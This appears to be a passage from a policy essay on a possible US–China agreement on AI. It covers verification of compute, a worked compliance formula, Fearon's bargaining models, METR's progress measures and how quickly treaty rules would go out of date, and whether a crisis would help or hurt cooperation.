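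This equipment needs what War on the Rocks calls "filterability". The inspected side must be able to confirm what the device collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore the rest. No one yet knows whether this is possible against a government that wants the secrets. Even measurements taken honestly could reveal a lot over time, since a rival could combine years of chip-use records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a company was preparing a new model. The records should therefore be as coarse as the rule allows, and the two sides should delete them on an agreed date.

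Each side would also know exactly how jointly built equipment worked and could practise deceiving it. Joint construction also takes time. Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems how to reliably scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes the UN brief's suggestion of jointly operated data centres. These would give engineers a place to test devices on harmless work before either government relied on them.

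The two governments could use different kinds of inspectors for different tasks. Their own officers could count chips now, since a count reveals little and each side would believe its own people. Mixed teams should work inside the clusters once the equipment is good enough, because rivals are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their code. A neutral agency would be most useful for inspecting data centres in third countries, where the host may not want American or Chinese officials in the building, and for passing warnings to states that have no inspectors of their own.

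## When members keep to the arrangement and when they leave

Inspectors can only raise the chance that a cheating government gets caught. A government deciding whether to cheat also considers what it could gain and what it would lose if caught. A short formula relates these three factors, and what it leaves out explains much of why agreements fail.

### A condition for compliance

A member keeps to the arrangement when

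p × (S + M) ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the others detect cheating, S is the penalty they would then impose, M is the value of the membership the cheat would lose, and G is what it gains by cheating. (In Coe and Vaynman's formula, S stood for the benefits that the other side would withdraw, which is closer to M here.)

Suppose that G is 30, p is 50%, S is 20 and M is 50. These numbers are invented and have no unit. The member can expect to lose 0.5 × 70, or 35, by cheating, so it complies. But a modest change in any one value reverses the result:

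| Change | Expected loss | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 30 | Complies |
| Chance of detection falls from 50% to 40% | 28 | 30 | Cheats |
| Penalty falls from 20 to 5 | 27.5 | 30 | Cheats |
| Value of membership falls from 50 to 35 | 27.5 | 30 | Cheats |
| Gain rises from 30 to 40 | 35 | 40 | Cheats |

A harsher penalty can make up for weak detection only up to a point. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching the cheat, S and M would have to add up to 300. Governments would probably doubt that a penalty that large would be imposed, because it would usually hurt the states imposing it too. A threat to withdraw the benefits of membership is easier to believe, since the other members can simply stop providing them.

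A member can also leave openly. It then loses M for certain but normally faces no penalty. In the example, a government loses 50 by leaving and 35 by cheating secretly, so one that wanted to break the limits would cheat. If the chance of detection rose above 50/70, or about 71%, leaving would bring the smaller loss. Good inspections may therefore lead some governments to leave instead of cheating, as perhaps happened with Russia, which suspended the CFE Treaty openly. The other members are better off when a government leaves than when it cheats secretly, because they know what has happened and can respond. They would be better off still if the agreement required several months' notice and kept inspectors in place until the notice ran out.

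### Joining and false accusations

The formula assumes that the state has already joined and that inspectors never accuse an honest member. Both assumptions matter, and they interact.

If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest member with probability f, and the member then suffers the same penalty and expulsion as a real cheat, honesty protects it less. The condition for complying becomes (p − f) × (S + M) ≥ G. With the original numbers, a 5% rate of false accusations leaves the extra expected loss from cheating at 31.5, just above the gain. A 10% rate reduces it to 28, which is below the gain, so the member cheats.

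A bigger penalty helps deter cheating, but it also discourages honest states from joining, because a false alarm could get them punished. Suppose an outsider can do openly what a cheat does in secret, and gains the same 30. A state will then join and comply only if M − f × (S + M) is at least 30. When the false-alarm rate f is 10%, any penalty S between 25 and 150 deters cheating and still leaves honest states willing to join. When f is 20%, only a penalty of exactly 50 does both, and above 20% no penalty can. Better detection and fewer false alarms are therefore much safer improvements than heavier penalties.

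The value of membership, M, also depends on who else belongs. Suppose M rises in proportion to the share of the world's AI compute that the arrangement covers, and is 50 when the United States and China are both members. On Miailhe's rough figures, the two hold about 90% of that compute. If a member with 5% of the compute left the arrangement, M would fall by less than three points. If the United States left, M would fall to about 8, and every remaining member would do better outside. Either of the two leading states might not need to cheat, since threatening to leave would be enough to win concessions.

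All this treats a state as making one decision with fixed values. Real governments are less tidy.

### What the formula leaves out

A government does not know p, so it acts on a guess, and officials who have put years into a secret project may be too confident that it will stay secret. Inspectors could deter more cheating by showing what they can find, for example by publishing the results of exercises in which a friendly state tries to hide a data centre from them, but this would also teach states that are cheating what to avoid.

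A government does not have a single set of interests. A president who faces an election in a year may care little about benefits that are ten years away. His successor may dislike the agreement because of who signed it, as Trump did with Biden's order on reporting large training runs, which he revoked. Domestic politics can also hold an agreement together if companies or voters come to depend on it.

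Repeated dealings usually help. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, connects cooperation with reciprocity, which works only if each state can tell whether the other is cooperating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows how quickly it has to tell. In his model, a state that cheats enjoys an extra gain until the other side notices, and after that cooperation ends for good. It complies if

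r × Δ ≤ ln((a + c) / (a − z))

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ is the delay before the others notice and respond, a is its yearly gain while cheating, c is its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, and z is its yearly share of the benefits of cooperating, which total 1.

For two equal partners, z is 0.5. If c is also 0.5, a is 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year (again, invented numbers), the right-hand side is 0.20, so the agreement holds if the others would notice cheating within about two years. If cheating is worth 20 a year instead of 5, they would have to notice within about six months. An unequal deal is also harder to keep. With a back at 5, a state that gets 0.3 of the benefits instead of 0.5 will comply only if the others would notice cheating within about 19 months.

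The threat of ending cooperation deters cheating only if losing that cooperation would still hurt the member that cheated. If a secret project produced a model that let a member defeat the other side's cyber defences or gain a permanent lead, that member might not care what anyone withdrew afterwards. Penalties would then deter only if inspectors found the project before it succeeded.

### Why a lasting deal is hard to agree

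Many theorists of cooperation concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon accepts that a long future helps states enforce an agreement. But governments first have to choose which agreement to enforce, and a long future can make that harder, because it is worth holding out for better terms if they will last for decades.

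Suppose Washington wants an AI agreement that leaves its chip controls alone and Beijing wants one that relaxes them. Both would prefer either version to none. Fearon treats this as a war of attrition, in which each side bears the cost of having no agreement and hopes that the other gives in first. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is

D / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D))

where D is the gap between the two versions, measured as a share of the yearly benefits, and c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses every year without a deal.

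In Fearon's example, D is 1, each side loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The two sides wait one year on average and have a 63% chance of settling within that time. If they care more about the future, so that r is 2%, the average wait grows to five years. If r stays at 10% but each side loses 10 a year, the average wait falls to six months. These figures come from the slowest of the model's solutions.

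Fearon finds this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Trade negotiators behaved similarly in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, making their key concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire.

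The model has a serious limitation, which Fearon acknowledges: it allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. In theory, negotiators who know each other's interests perfectly and can make any offer will normally settle at once. They delay when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is then a way to show that one can wait. That describes Washington and Beijing quite well, since each suspects that the other is behind and wants a slowdown for that reason.

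Fearon also explains why governments may not bargain at all. If they expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. They might discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague, or do nothing. The Soviet Union refused inspectors on its soil in the 1950s, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, compared an inspector who promised not to spy to a mouse that promised to leave the cheese alone. Serious talks on limiting missiles followed once governments could count them by satellite. The September agreement between Trump and Xi looks like a vague agreement of this kind, since it doesn't define the incidents it covers. If so, research on verification could lead to real bargaining, though it would not settle which government makes concessions on chips.

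A shorter agreement can be easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the benefits will last only a few years, because they have less to gain by holding out. But a state that cheats on a short agreement also has less to lose. Governments could reduce this problem by putting an expiry date on the limits on training runs but not on the inspections. They would then renegotiate how large a training run to allow while inspections continued.

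Larger groups can also threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out too long. When Britain stalled over the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free-trade area without it. The same threat might work on the United Arab Emirates, but not on the United States or China, because an AI agreement without either of them would be worth little to the rest.

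### Companies, rising powers and unpunishable members

Companies own most AI models, whereas the governments that sign arms control treaties usually own the weapons. In the United States, these companies also know far more about their models than the government does. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, point out that most regulators lack the computers to test frontier models themselves and rely on what developers choose to report. A company could therefore break an agreement and keep the gain, while its government faced the penalty despite honestly believing that it was complying.

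If a company broke the rules without its government's knowledge, other members could not easily tell this apart from a violation that the government had secretly approved. A sensible rule would let a government keep its membership if it found the violation, reported it quickly and punished the company, but expel a government that hid it. To deter violations, each member would also need domestic penalties large enough to matter to a frontier developer, and the voluntary White House accord has no such penalties.

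Shifts in power are harder to deal with. Retaliation works between equals because each can hurt the other as much in the future as it can today. If cheating, or even honest compliance, makes one side much stronger, the other may be unable to retaliate. Tingley describes this as a commitment problem, because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The state that expects to fall behind then has more reason to choose a damaging conflict now, and that reason is stronger the more it values the future.

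AI may produce shifts like this unusually fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

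Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead and double their pace of progress while their rivals keep to the old one. After a year they would be 18 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. The lead would be almost ten months if they progressed at 1.3 times the old pace, and 30 months at three times. It would not grow if the rivals sped up equally, which they may well do, since they can use AI in their research too. But a government that feared the 30-month case would find it hard to agree to give up its chance of catching up.

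The terms of an agreement can reduce this fear or add to it. An equal cap on the size of training runs would let the follower catch up, so the leader would object, while the follower would object to a freeze on all development because it would preserve the lead. A compromise might let the follower train up to the leader's current level and then hold both there, but Washington would have to accept parity with Beijing, which it has shown no sign of doing.

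The leader may also be impossible to punish. In the first example, if no one dares to penalise the strongest member and it values membership at only 20, it would expect to lose 20 and gain 30 by cheating, even if the others were certain to detect it. More inspectors would therefore not deter it. Russia was in a similar position after it broke the Budapest Memorandum, because it could veto any action by the Security Council.

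Raising the value of membership is more promising. The United States already has the best chips and models, so it would not need an AI agreement to get them. It might value reliable information about what Chinese developers were doing, which it cannot get any other way. If the agreement let American inspectors gather that information and ended their access as soon as the United States cheated, the potential loss might be enough to deter cheating, even without sanctions.

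Disputes over other issues can still break the arrangement. Fearon notes an argument by the political scientist Robert Keohane that bundling issues helps governments strike bargains, since one can give way on trade in return for something on security. But bundling also allows a dispute over one issue to disrupt cooperation on the others. If China's reward for accepting inspection were access to American chips, a measure like the US chip rule of November 2026 could take that reward away for reasons unrelated to compliance. A crisis over Taiwan would be worse, because it would threaten the chip supply as well as the talks. China probably won't sign without some bundling, but the two governments could limit the damage by specifying in the agreement which chips China may buy while inspectors find it in compliance. Washington then couldn't change the reward without visibly breaking its promise.

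### How quickly the rules would age

The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. An AI agreement on the same schedule would be badly out of date by its first review.

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the time horizon would double 15 times in five years and grow about 33,000-fold. METR (2026) found a slower doubling time of 196 days over a longer series going back to GPT-2 in 2019.

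| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | About 33,000 times | About 640 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

The top row is not a forecast. A model that can now do an hour's work would be able to do about 16 years' work at the faster rate and about four months' work at the slower one, so the result depends on which rate continues, and either could change. Progress is also getting harder to measure. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that even its expanded set of tasks is nearly too easy for the best models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is true of the abilities most relevant to AI research.

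The horizon may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models in new tests to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. A longer horizon also does not make a model proportionally more dangerous. These are good reasons to doubt the number of doublings, but even at the slower rate, a five-year review would come far too late.

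A standing technical body could change the limits between reviews. Governments already allow this for some dangerous substances. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on ozone-damaging chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member, normally after six months, without a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members took until November 2019 to agree to list such agents, and the listing took effect in June 2020. At the faster rate, those 27 months would contain almost seven doublings.

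Banking regulators have a quicker method. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began scoring the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. An AI agreement could likewise attach duties to test results. A model that scored above a set level for breaking into computer networks would need stronger security and an outside inspection before release, and no council would have to meet. This would suit dangers that testers can measure well but do little for abilities that depend on judgement, where METR's tests are least settled.

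A body that changes thresholds needs evidence that developers control. Anthropic let METR see internal data for its study but had the right to redact the report. According to Infobae, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Governments would be unlikely to accept a new limit on their companies based on evidence they could not see.

Member governments would also have to give up some control over the rules. If each government can veto every change, the rules will change slowly, but a government without a veto may be bound by a limit it would never have agreed to. One compromise is to let experts tighten a limit immediately and give governments a few months to overturn the change jointly. A government that disliked the change could still leave, but it could not keep the old limit in place for everyone by withholding its consent.

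### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction untenable. They do not want a disaster, but they argue that a crisis can weaken vetoes and concentrate authority for a short time, and that governments should prepare for this now.

Chatham House's best example of a crisis that led to lasting cooperation is the financial crisis of 2008. All the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments created the Financial Stability Board from an earlier body. Both still exist. Chatham House concludes that crises more often lead governments to use existing mechanisms than to create new ones.

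The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a much smaller effect. In one day the malware, later linked to North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Britain strengthened its cyber authorities, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared response.

COVID-19 is a difficult case for their argument. The pandemic hurt every major power, and the World Health Organization already existed and declared an emergency in January 2020. Governments still chose different policies, from China's strict quarantines to Sweden's largely voluntary measures. Shared harm and an existing institution were evidently not enough to hold them to a common plan. The organisation could advise governments but could not compel them, and an AI body that only published warnings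 would be in the same position.

Governments can also move toward a deal without a crisis. They signed the CFE Treaty without a disaster to prompt them, and Trump and Xi restarted AI talks in May 2026 without one. Fearon lists new scientific knowledge, a change of government and new technology among the things that can make a deal possible.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are a partial test of the crisis argument. Governments responded with an incident channel, two declarations and some national plans, but no binding international limits. The damage may have been too small to produce a treaty, but if defenders of the argument say that about every incident that doesn't produce one, no evidence could count against it.

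Rules made in a crisis have a mixed record. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention, still in force, that requires states to warn others about nuclear accidents that could affect them. The US Congress tightened banking rules with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 but loosened them for many medium-sized banks in 2018. Leicht, who also expects agreements only after something goes wrong, warns that politicians at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts and imposed terms on Germany that helped to destabilise Europe. He prefers the narrow 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a model, but the United States left it after three years.

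The compliance formula may explain why such rules weaken. A disaster makes membership seem more valuable and cheating less attractive. As people forget, both effects wear off, and in the first example a fall in M from 50 to 35 was enough to make a member cheat. The Chernobyl convention may have lasted because its members have to do little in ordinary times, whereas a limit on frontier training would burden them every day.

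The kind of disaster matters too. In the 2008 financial crisis, no major power could plausibly claim that another had attacked it. If an American model shut down a Chinese power grid, Beijing might not believe it was an accident, and the crisis could end the talks instead of saving them. An incident channel and inspectors would give Beijing some way to check, but governments would have to set them up beforehand, when they had little reason to hurry.
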